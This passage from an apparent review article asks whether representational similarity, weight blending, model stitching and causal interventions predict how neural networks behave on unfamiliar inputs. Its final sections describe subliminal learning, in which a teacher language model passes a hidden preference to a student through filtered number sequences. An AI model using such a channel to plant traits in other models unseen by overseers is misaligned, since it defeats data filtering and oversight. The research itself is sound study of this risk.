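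Finally, the 19 networks included untrained versions of several designs. Suppose there are 15 trained networks and 4 untrained ones, which makes 105 pairs of trained networks and 66 other pairs. Suppose also that pairs of trained networks score three standard deviations higher than the rest on both representational and behavioral similarity, but that the two scores are otherwise unrelated. The correlation across all pairs would still be

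$$\frac{p(1-p)\times 3^2}{1+p(1-p)\times 3^2} \approx 0.68, \qquad p = \frac{105}{171}$$

This example is invented, but the real gap was about as large. By Procrustes distance, pairs of trained networks were 3.73 standard deviations more similar than pairs of one trained and one untrained network. The three measures that correlated best with behavior were also the best at telling trained networks from untrained ones. Much of that correlation may therefore come from separating trained networks from untrained ones, which can be done without a similarity measure. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they studied coarse differences between networks and left subtler ones, such as different starting weights, to later work.

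Their study also found that behavior differed little between architectures. It included convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and transformers, which let distant parts of an image influence one another directly. The researchers checked whether two convolutional networks gave more similar answers than a convolutional network and a transformer did. The behavioral measure that best separated the two architectures did so by only 0.61 standard deviations, while the one that was worst at separating trained from untrained networks did so by 1.68.

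One measure of representations that matches individual units separated the two architectures by 1.61 standard deviations. Two networks can therefore have clearly different representations because of their design and still make similar mistakes. The designs weren't equivalent, though, because the transformers were more accurate on average. The new readouts may have hidden further differences.

### Does any measure win throughout?

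The *ReSi* benchmark compares 24 similarity measures on six tests, with seven data sets of graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other), language and images. For the two tests that concern behavior, the researchers trained ten models on each data set, varying only the random seed, and correlated the similarity of each pair with the difference in their accuracy or in their individual outputs. For the other four tests, they decided in advance which representations should be similar, based on how they had trained the models or which layers they compared.

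The table shows how CKA performed on one model design and one data set from each domain. The figures for accuracy, outputs and layers are rank correlations. The other figures measure how well CKA separated groups of models that the researchers had trained differently. In every case, 1 is a perfect result.

| What the measure should detect | Graphs | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | 0.27 | -0.06 | 0.36 |
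| Differences in individual outputs | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Training on wrong labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on an artificial shortcut | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Training on altered inputs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

No measure was best for every type of data. Over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. A measure based on shared nearest neighbors ranked first for images, and Procrustes distance always ranked in the top half. PWCCA, which had given the best predictions on HANS, had a correlation of -0.33 with accuracy differences between BERT models that classified movie reviews, meaning that pairs with higher PWCCA similarity tended to differ more in accuracy.

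In these examples, none of the 24 measures had a correlation above 0.42 with differences in accuracy. Several better predicted differences in individual outputs, with correlations of up to 0.63. That makes sense, because models that give different answers can still have the same accuracy. But each correlation is based on only ten models, so small differences between measures mean little.

Neither of the behavioral tests measured behavior under shift, since representations and outputs came from the same ordinary test data. The shortcut test did use unfamiliar inputs. The researchers added an artificial clue to the training data that always matched the right label for some groups of models, and matched it only sometimes or at random for others. They then compared representations on test inputs where the clue was random. CKA separated the groups perfectly for graphs and images but poorly for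 language, where even the best measure scored only 0.64. Similarity measures can therefore reveal that models rely on different clues, but this test used inputs that separate the clue from the right answer, which a developer may not have.

The test with altered training inputs came closer to what a developer needs, because training on such inputs often makes a model more robust. It checked whether a similarity measure could use ordinary inputs to distinguish models trained on altered data from models that weren't. But it didn't compare similarity with the models' accuracy on altered inputs, so a high score shows only that a measure can recover how the researchers trained the models.

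### Does similarity carry over to other data?

Two models that are similar on one data set may not be similar on another. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for every pair of 64 image networks on each of 23 data sets. The scores varied between data sets, especially for pairs that were neither very similar nor very different on average. The order of the pairs was more stable. Between two data sets, the pairs' scores correlated at 0.756 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.124.

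The networks' training objective had the most effect on how stable their similarities were across data sets, while architecture made little difference. Similarities were most stable for networks that had learned from images without labels or captions. They were least stable between networks trained to predict labels and networks trained to match images with captions. Similarities measured on some data sets, such as aircraft photographs and medical images, agreed poorly with those measured on almost all the others. A developer who plans to use a model on unusual images therefore has less reason to rely on similarity measured on common ones.

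These predictions were about similarity on a different data set, not behavior. Ciernik and colleagues examined behavior only within each data set. On sets that cover a single domain, such as flowers, networks with similar representations usually had similar accuracy. On ImageNet, this relation was weak, and many pairs did well despite dissimilar representations. The researchers suggest that varied photographs contain many clues, so networks can succeed in different ways.

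One might hope to combine the two kinds of result. If similarity on familiar data predicts similarity on new data, and similarity on new data predicts behavior there, then similarity on familiar data should predict behavior on new data. But correlations don't combine so easily. If A and B have correlation $r_{AB}$, and B and C have correlation $r_{BC}$, then the correlation between A and C is guaranteed only to satisfy

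$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

The lower limit for the correlation between similarity on familiar inputs and behavior on new inputs is 0.06. This assumes a correlation of 0.756 between similarity on familiar inputs and similarity on new ones, and of 0.70, the highest that Bo and colleagues found, between similarity and behavior on new inputs. The true correlation could be much higher, and would be 0.53 if similarity on familiar inputs were related to behavior on new inputs only through similarity on new inputs. But the two studies used different networks and measures, so only a direct test could establish the correlation.

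### Comparing a network with itself

Some researchers predict robustness by comparing representations within a single network. *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues, 2023) studied networks that estimate properties of the universe, such as how much matter it contains, from simulated maps. The networks learned from maps made by one simulation program and were then tested on maps made by another.

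A network trained on maps of gas temperature estimated two properties with $R^2$ scores of 0.99 and 0.98 on familiar maps, but 0.16 and -10.61 on maps from outside its training conditions. Always guessing the average would give an $R^2$ of 0, so the second estimate was far worse than that. A network trained on maps of matter density kept its scores of 0.99 and 0.98 on the new maps. The researchers then used CKA to compare the layers within each network. In the network that failed, the layers became much more alike on the new maps, as if the later layers were hardly processing them further. In the robust network, early and late layers remained clearly different.

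This comparison doesn't predict behavior from familiar inputs, because the warning sign appeared only on the new maps. It could still be useful, since it doesn't require labels for the new maps. But the evidence is only two cases, and they also differ in other ways. The two programs' matter maps looked more alike than their temperature maps, so the robust network may have faced an easier shift.

In a larger study, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) did test models under a shift. They trained 48 image classifiers that differed in architecture, training objective and other settings. The images were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the researchers trained each classifier on three of these styles and tested it on the fourth. They measured how similarly each classifier processed its three training styles, then correlated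 that score with its accuracy on the new style. The idea is that a classifier that recognizes a dog in the same way in photographs, paintings and cartoons may also recognize one in a sketch.

The correlation was 0.58 for CKA, 0.23 for SVCCA (another form of canonical correlation analysis) and 0.14 for RSA. Accuracy on familiar styles had a higher correlation, 0.73. On two larger collections of images, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.47 for CKA, compared with 0.68 and 0.62 for accuracy on familiar images. Choosing a classifier by CKA would usually have given worse results than choosing the one that was most accurate on familiar images.

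These figures are only indirect evidence about the usual measures, because Banerjee and colleagues applied those measures to numerical summaries of each classifier's circuits rather than to ordinary representations. A circuit is the set of units and connections that produce the classifier's decision for a given class. The researchers' own measure, which compares the structure of the circuits directly, had a correlation of 0.88. Its score is higher when a classifier uses similar circuits for the same class in different styles, and lower when it uses similar circuits for different classes.

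*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) also looks within a single network for signs that it will fail on unfamiliar inputs. It finds that these failures are correlated with representations that compress each kind of object too much. If that pattern holds widely, similarity between two networks could be a bad sign, since both might have the same weakness.

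### Similar language models in the same game

Representational similarity might also matter when language models interact. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They measured similarity by CKA on ordinary texts, such as passages from Wikipedia and math problems, then had the models play games in all 276 pairs, including each model with itself.

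In one game, a model gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess the secret word. In another, both models could pay into a common pot, which grew by 30 percent before they split it equally. Each dollar paid in returned 65 cents to each player, so the giver lost 35 cents but the pair gained 30 cents overall. In a third, each model demanded a share of a dollar, and both got nothing if their demands totaled more than a dollar. The fourth rewarded models for choosing a number close to two-thirds of the average choice.

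More similar pairs did better in all four games, even after the researchers allowed for each model's general tendency to do well or badly. They estimate that a rise in CKA from 0 to 1 on Wikipedia text goes with 88 percent more correct guesses, 35 percent more money in the contribution game, 30 percent more in the dollar game, and scores only 4.5 percent higher in the number game. When two models pooled ideas and then wrote haiku or short stories, more similar pairs produced more repetitive work, though its quality showed no clear trend.

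The prediction here was across tasks, since the texts had nothing to do with the games. But the games may have resembled the models' training data, and the outcome measured was not how similarly the models behaved. Two models that each demand 60 cents of the dollar act identically and earn nothing, while two that demand 60 and 40 cents act differently and receive the whole dollar between them.

Potter and colleagues checked whether similar models succeeded because they made similar choices. In the contribution and dollar games, representational similarity still predicted earnings after they controlled for the difference between the models' choices, and that difference had no significant effect. In the number game, the difference in choices predicted earnings, and representational similarity had no significant effect. The study therefore offers some guidance on which models will work well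 together, but it doesn't show that one model's conduct can be predicted from another's.

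## Comparing models by blending or swapping their parts

Comparing two models' activity shows what information they hold, but a model may never use some of that information. To find out what a model uses, researchers can change part of it and see whether its output changes. In the earlier example of cows and camels, two models represent every picture by the same two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, and they agree on all the training pictures. Suppose a researcher shows both models a cow on grass, coded as (+1, +1), and changes the first number to -1, its value for a camel on sand. Model A, which classifies by the animal, now answers "camel". Model B, which classifies by the background, still answers "cow".

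This test distinguishes the models without a picture of a cow on sand, because the researcher creates the unfamiliar combination inside them. It is easy here only because we know what each number represents. In a real network, thousands of numbers may jointly encode the animal, and the researcher has to find out how. The altered state may also be one that no real input would produce, in which case the model's response may not resemble its behavior in use.

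### Blending the weights of two models

If two models have the same design, a researcher can average their weights and test whether the result still works. More generally, if $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the models' lists of weights, a blend with share $\alpha$ of model A is

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

Two models have linear mode connectivity if every blend between them performs about as well as they do. Researchers usually judge this by the loss $L$, the measure of error that training reduces. The barrier height is the most by which a blend's loss exceeds the same mixture of the two models' own losses:

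$$BH = \max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big]$$

Blending two models is meant to show whether they use the same strategy. If they do, their remaining differences should average out, but if they don't, the blended model should carry out neither strategy.

Two models can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, suppose a network with one hidden unit multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights (1, 1) and (-1, -1) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (0, 0), always returns 0. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity usually requires either sharing the early part of training or first matching up the two models' units. Transformers, the design behind most language models, can be rearranged in further ways without changing their function, and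 *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that accounting for these rearrangements can shrink or remove barriers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends this kind of matching to large models trained independently.

Fine-tuned copies of one base model largely avoid the problem because they start from the same weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, blended every pair of the hundred BERT models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. They measured the loss of the blends on ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, familiar data on which all the models do about equally well. They first took the five best and five worst models on the HANS category where accuracy varied most. Blends of two of the best models kept a low loss, as did blends of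 two of the worst, but blends of a good model and a bad one had a higher loss.

To sort all hundred models, the researchers used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any stretch of the path between two models. Suppose the loss along a path is 0.50, 0.40, 0.48, 0.40 and 0.50. No blend does worse than the two models at the ends, so the barrier height is 0. But the loss rises by 0.08 between the two low points, so the convexity gap is 0.08. A clustering algorithm that used only these gaps split the models into two groups.

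| | Larger cluster (88 models) | Smaller cluster (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on familiar MNLI pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on the HANS category | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Standard deviation on the HANS category | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |

The best model in the smaller cluster scored only about 16 percent on HANS. Models in that cluster seem to treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger cluster take more account of grammar, but they tend to treat a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it, so that "If the judge slept, the actor left" would imply that the judge slept. The smaller cluster did better on examples of that kind, so the clusters differ in strategy as well as quality.

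The figures in the table imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 29 percent of the variance in HANS accuracy. A model's exact position relative to the two clusters predicted accuracy better. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 when the researchers measured the loss on 256 sentence pairs, and a larger one with 512. The clusters also don't show which strategy is better, so a developer would have to learn how at least one member of each cluster behaves on the new inputs.

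Convexity gaps measured on the training data alone also predicted HANS accuracy, which makes the method more practical. In a second task, recognizing duplicate questions, models near the center of a cluster moved further into it as fine-tuning continued, so it might be possible to detect a model's strategy before training ends.

The evidence beyond MNLI is weaker. For duplicate questions, the two clusters had average scores of 43.6 and 42.4 on a test with rearranged words, and they differed more clearly on familiar questions. In a grammar task, only one of 48 models differed from the rest. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues found that the plain distance between two models' weights predicted their strategies very well, so the barriers may not be what matters.

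Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, applied the method to three language models with 8 or 9 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on a task in English and, separately, on the same task in another language, then tested blends of the two versions in the other language. The versions mostly connected on sentence implication and reading comprehension, but mostly failed to connect on math problems. Further training on 500 examples in the other language, confined to the first or middle third of the layers, usually restored the connection for math.

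Lee and colleagues' results don't show that connectivity predicts how well a model will handle a new language. They count two versions as connected only if the English one performs as well as the other, so success in the new language is part of their definition. They also measured connectivity on the new language. Their math results cover only four combinations of model and language, because fine-tuning had made the model worse in the other 23. In two of the four, the versions performed about equally well but had a barrier between them.

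### Joining the front of one model to the back of another

Stitching runs an input through the early layers of one model and passes the result to the late layers of another. If the combination still does the task, the second model can use what the first computed. Unlike CKA and RSA, this test depends on how the late layers use a representation.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) stitched together the ten best and ten worst of the same BERT models on the same HANS category. They passed activity directly from one model to the other without translating it. This is reasonable for copies of one base model, since their units probably still play the same roles.

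The researchers tested the stitched models only on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joining two models from the same group hardly lowered accuracy at any layer. Joining a good model to a bad one was harmless if the switch came early, but accuracy fell significantly once the first model supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, or nine layers of a twelve-layer BERT. CKA also separated the two groups in these late layers. The two groups thus seem to process sentences in much the same way until the late layers, where their strategies diverge.

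This is a second sign that familiar inputs can reveal a difference that matters on unfamiliar ones. However, Brown and colleagues used HANS results to choose the two groups, leaving out the 80 models in between, and didn't test whether stitching could have found the groups without those results. They describe a split by HANS accuracy as essentially equivalent to the split by connectivity. That seems too strong, because accuracy varies widely within the larger cluster. The claim is more plausible for the extremes, since the ten worst models probably come mostly from the smaller cluster.

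Models with different starting weights need a translator between them, usually a small linear layer that researchers train while keeping both models fixed. With the pictures of cows and camels, this layer could turn one model's signal for grass into the other model's signal for a cow. The stitched model would make no mistakes on the training pictures, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that both models recognize animals in the same way.

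Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed between models that rely on different features. They used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background color, and trained some models to classify by shape and others by color. At every layer they tried, they could stitch a color model into a shape model without losing accuracy. They then trained a stitch on plain patches of color, feeding into a model that had learned only gray digits. The combination was 100 percent accurate, compared with 99 percent for the digit model on its own task.

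Stitching can work even without a first model. Smith and colleagues created random vectors that clustered around one center for each class and fed them through a stitch into the late layers of an ImageNet classifier. The stitched version assigned at least 96.6 percent of them to the intended classes, though the classifier gets only 76.1 percent of real photographs right. In another test, they stitched a digit classifier to itself so that it classified each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on. They argue that a stitch mainly needs well-separated clusters, which it can match to the clusters the second model normally receives, regardless of what put each input in its cluster.

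A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because the representations may be incompatible or training may have missed a good translation. *Model Stitching* (2023) had already found that late layers of one network could feed much earlier layers of another, although its authors expected only nearby layers to match. The objection is weaker against the BERT experiment, because a direct connection can't learn to match up clusters.

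Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, try to repair stitching for models that need a translator. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the first model represents it almost exactly as it does the real image. They then train the stitch on these artificial images to reproduce the second model's responses to them. If the second model relies on something the first one ignores, the artificial images won't contain it, so the second model will respond to them differently than to the real images. The stitch will then learn a translation that fails on real images.

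One of Athanasiadis and colleagues' models had learned to classify photographs by colored pixels that the researchers had added as a clue. On ordinary photographs, it did barely better than guessing. Both this model and a normal classifier did well on the images used for the comparison, and under standard stitching they scored as very similar in the deep layers. With the artificial images, their similarity quickly fell to chance level, while two normal classifiers with different seeds remained much more similar. This is promising because the comparison used images with the added pixels and still picked out a model that fails without them. But the researchers tested only image classifiers, and they didn't check whether smaller differences in the score predict smaller differences in behavior.

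### Swapping the steps of a calculation

Blending and stitching test whole models or large parts of them. Interchange interventions test a particular explanation of how a model reaches its answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use them to predict when a language model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt will be right. One of their tasks is to say whether an item's price lies within a given range. The method has four steps:

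1. Propose an algorithm. Let $P$ be true if the price is above the lower limit, and $Q$ be true if it is below the upper limit. The answer is "yes" if both are true and "no" otherwise.
2. Locate the variables. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, the researchers found $P$ in layers 8 to 10 and $Q$ in layers 11 and 12, at the point where the model processes the whole-number part of the price.
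3. Swap their values between familiar prompts. Suppose one prompt has a range of 5 to 10 dollars and a price of 7, so the answer is "yes". In another, the range is 8 to 12 dollars and the price is 6, so $P$ is false. If the researchers copy the second prompt's $P$ into the model while it works on the first, the answer should change to "no".
4. Repeat the swap with a new prompt. Suppose the prices are now in pounds and the model answers "yes". If it used the same algorithm, both $P$ and $Q$ must be true inside it. Copying its $P$ into familiar prompts where only $P$ is false should turn their answers from "no" to "yes", and likewise for $Q$. The more often this works, the more likely the new answer is to be right.

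A variable rarely sits in a single unit, so the second step searches for a set of directions that carry it. If the rows of a matrix $D$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, a swap changes the first prompt's representation $r_1$ to

$$r_{new} = (I - D^\top D)\,r_1 + D^\top D\,r_2$$

This takes the part along those directions from the second prompt's representation, $r_2$, and leaves the rest unchanged. The search adjusts $D$ until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts. As with a learned stitch, a search that is too flexible could produce those effects even if the model doesn't normally use that algorithm. Restricting the search to linear directions limits this risk, but it can miss variables that a model encodes nonlinearly.

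The fourth step needs no correct answers for the new prompts, but it can miss the model's mistakes when researchers infer the expected values from the model's own answer. If the model wrongly judges that 7 is below 5, it will answer "no", and swapping its false $P$ into other prompts will change their answers to "no", as expected. The swap shows that $P$ governs the output, but not that the model computed $P$ correctly.

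### How well the swaps predict correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with two shifts each. Besides the price task, the model had to pick out a name that occurs only once in a sentence, name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice questions, and follow an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter. The researchers chose shifts that lowered accuracy without changing the task, including typing errors, other languages and reworded prompts. These prompts count as unfamiliar because they differ from the ones used to verify the algorithm, so some may still resemble the model's training data.

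The measure of success was AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The swaps improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84 percent over earlier methods and gave the best result on 8 of the 10 shifts. The table compares the swaps with the best method that doesn't use the located variables on six shifts.

| Shift | Model's accuracy, familiar to new | Best earlier method | Swaps |
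|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Chinese names instead of English ones | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| City prompts in Japanese | 90% to 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Example cities all from Suriname | 90% to 72% | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option in multiple choice | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter prompts | 97% to 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

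The earlier methods either use the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own output, or train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activity whether the answer is right. On familiar price prompts, a probe at the end of the prompt scored 0.955 and the swaps scored 0.907. After the change of currency, the probe fell to 0.627, while the swaps fell only to 0.856. The probe had presumably learned signs of a correct answer that happened to hold for dollar prices.

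A probe's score also depended on where in the model it was applied. For Chinese names, a probe at the located variable scored 0.806, while one at the end of the prompt scored 0.607 and one on the remaining activity scored 0.541. All three were the same kind of classifier, so the difference must come from their location. This supports the idea that the parts a model uses predict its behavior better than parts that merely correlate with success.

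As the shift grew, the swaps also kept predicting correct answers well, while the model's confidence became a worse predictor. In the city task, the prompt contains two examples before the question. When the example cities were in Vietnam, the model was right 89 percent of the time, and the swaps and its confidence predicted its correct answers about equally well, both with an AUC-ROC of 0.93. When the example cities were in Suriname, the swaps still had an AUC-ROC of 0.93, but the best confidence measure had fallen to 0.74.

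The advantage was small on the multiple-choice questions, where researchers knew little about how the model works. The questions cover subjects from abstract algebra to international law, but the proposed algorithm describes only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. On familiar questions, confidence did slightly better than the swaps (0.810 versus 0.785). Variables that strongly affect the output don't always predict well. Some in early layers predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

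These results concern particular answers, not just average accuracy. But the method compares a model's working on a new input with its own verified working on familiar inputs, not with another model's. Finding the same algorithm in two models would be a reason to expect similar answers wherever both continue to use it, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Their shift experiments used only one model, from 2024, and tasks much simpler than what AI agents do now.

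### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

An algorithm such as "check $P$, then check $Q$" simplifies what a model does, and a simplification can match the model perfectly on familiar inputs but not on new ones. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with small transformers trained to close brackets in the right order, using 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The models were perfect on familiar arrangements, nearly perfect on new ones, and right about 75 percent of the time on deeper nesting.

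The researchers then simplified attention, the step that selects which earlier brackets the model uses. Attention works by comparing lists of numbers, and the simplified version kept only the few directions in which those lists varied most. With four directions, it gave almost the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the original still succeeded, but the simplified version often gave different answers, so predictions based on it would have overestimated how often the original fails.

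A different simplification, which forced the model to use only the highest-scoring earlier bracket, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model closely matched the original on both familiar and new arrangements, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. A simplified model can therefore match the original under one kind of new condition but not another.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character in Java programs. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on three other programming languages, but no less well on more deeply nested Java. The gap was widest for tasks that require precise rules, such as copying a name from earlier in the program. In one model, simplifying the part that seemed to do this copying preserved 75 percent of the correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as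 few as 61 percent in another language.

One likely cause is that the researchers used familiar inputs to choose which directions to keep. Directions that vary little on those inputs can still matter on others, which is also why CKA can miss important differences. Fitting the simplification to more varied inputs might help, but only if someone can anticipate how new inputs will vary. Huang and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the swap on each new input instead of assuming that the algorithm still applies. Their check can show that a model has stopped using the familiar algorithm, but not what it is doing instead.

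## Shared architecture, training data and starting weights

Two models may also act alike because they came about in similar ways. This is the cheapest evidence of similarity, since nobody has to query the models or look inside them. It is also vague, because "the same kind of model" can refer to at least seven things that two models may share:

- their architecture, such as the transformer design
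- their size
- the body of text or images they learned from (the corpus)
- the order in which they saw it
- their random starting weights
- their base model, if both are fine-tuned versions of it
- a teacher, if one learned from the other's outputs or both learned from a third model's

Two models can have the same starting weights only if they have the same architecture and size. Copies of one base model share all their training up to the point of copying and differ only in what happened afterward. A model can learn from another model's outputs without sharing its architecture, training data or starting weights, so a company can train its model to imitate a competitor's without knowing how the competitor's model works.

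### Architecture, size and training text

Architecture seems to matter little for ordinary behavior. It had only a weak effect on the answers of the image networks discussed earlier. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found something similar in language models. They trained 18 small models, six each with the transformer, Mamba and RWKV architectures. They also examined public transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, some of them trained on a different corpus. Counting snapshots from throughout training, they had 1,418 versions to compare.

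The researchers recorded the probability that each version gave to more than 110,000 words in web sentences that were not in the training data. They tried to predict these probabilities from three simple facts about each word: how common it is, how often it follows the preceding four words in a large corpus, and how close its meaning is to that of the rest of the sentence.

All the models went through the same phases. At first, their predictions mostly followed how common a word is, then depended less on that and more on the preceding words, until the balance settled. At their best, the three facts explained between 86 and 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions, and after the earliest steps they always explained at least half. From the 80th training step onward, the predictions of the 18 small models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

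That figure is weak evidence that the models are similar, because any model that has learned some English will give common words a high probability. If the three facts explained 93 percent of the variation in each of two models in the same way, the models would correlate at 0.93 even if everything else about them were unrelated. The facts explain less later in training, so the models probably have something else in common, but the correlation doesn't show what.

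The study also provides little evidence about behavior outside training conditions. Its sentences were new but ordinary, and its Mamba and RWKV models were tiny and only briefly trained. Models give common words too much weight even after they have learned to use the context, and this result may still carry over to unusual inputs. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that large models keep predicting familiar phrases where these are wrong. Any system that learned by predicting text could be expected to make some errors of this kind, whatever its architecture.

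### A preference hidden in numbers

Researchers can test the other kinds of shared origin separately using subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student's fine-tuning data contained neither the instruction nor the word "owl", yet the student became more likely to name the owl as its favorite animal.

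In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student model fine-tuned on a teacher's numbers changed its answers about animals, so the effect extends to inputs very unlike the fine-tuning data. Researchers can vary how the teacher and student are related to see when the student still follows the teacher. A preference passed through numbers mostly when the two had the same base model.

They also gave a mathematical reason why a common start should matter. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a little training changes the teacher's weights by $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the table of how strongly each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then change by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

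$$s = \eta\,J^\top J\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student's change therefore never points away from the teacher's, and it points partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's outputs on numbers have changed. If $\Delta$ came from a small training step that made the teacher prefer owls, the student's step makes the student prefer owls too.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both 0. Its output on number prompts is their sum, and its preference for owls is the first weight. Training a teacher copy to prefer owls raises its first weight to 1, which also raises its output on number prompts to 1. A student copy trained to match that output raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so its preference for owls becomes 0.5. In a model with different starting weights, the preference for owls might depend on the difference between the weights,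 and raising both equally would leave it unchanged.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated a demonstration by Cloud and colleagues. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and left three other outputs untrained. They then trained a student network with the same starting weights only to match the first network's three untrained outputs on images of random noise. The student learned to classify digits without seeing a digit or a label.

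*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the argument guarantees movement toward the teacher only for a single step near the common start, whereas real training takes many steps. The student could later move away from the teacher, although *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the pull toward the teacher lasts in small models that classify digits.

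The argument also doesn't show that a common start is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a separate reason to think it is. The student has to share the internal structures that link a preference to particular changes in the numbers. If training on similar data doesn't create the same structures in separate models, only a common start can provide them. Researchers can test whether such training creates them.

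### Which parts of a shared origin matter

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran this test on models with well-documented histories, mostly versions of the 160-million-weight Pythia transformer. They fine-tuned teachers to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then had the teachers write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned students on 10,000 of these sequences. Control students learned from numbers written by a model without the added preference.

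The researchers repeated this thousands of times with different training settings. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control student did. The gains are in percentage points over a matched control and cover only the runs that passed this test. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the one used here has about a billion weights.

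| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same start, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
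| OLMo: different start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: different start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

If the teachers' preferences had no effect, fewer than 6 percent of runs would usually beat every control. The teachers therefore passed on some preference in every row, so none of these kinds of shared origin is necessary. But the effect was far stronger between copies of the same model than between any other pair.

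Cloud and colleagues' argument covers only the "same model" rows, where the teacher and the student begin fine-tuning from identical trained weights. Models that share only their random starting weights already have different weights by the time fine-tuning begins, though in Pythia some effect of the common start evidently persisted. Sharing the data order helped much less, and without a common start it didn't increase the share of successful runs.

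For OLMo, however, common starting weights made no visible difference when the corpora differed, while a common corpus raised the share of successful runs from 37 to 48 percent. One possible reason is that a new corpus changes a model more than a new ordering of the same text does, and so erases more of what the starting weights contributed. All the Pythia models in the table learned from the same corpus, even those that differ in both starting weights and data order.

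Repeating a model's training doesn't fully reproduce the model either. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia with its original starting weights, data order and software version, but on different hardware. Preferences transferred between the copy and the original only about as strongly as between models trained on the data in different orders. Tiny rounding differences may have added up over 143,000 training steps.

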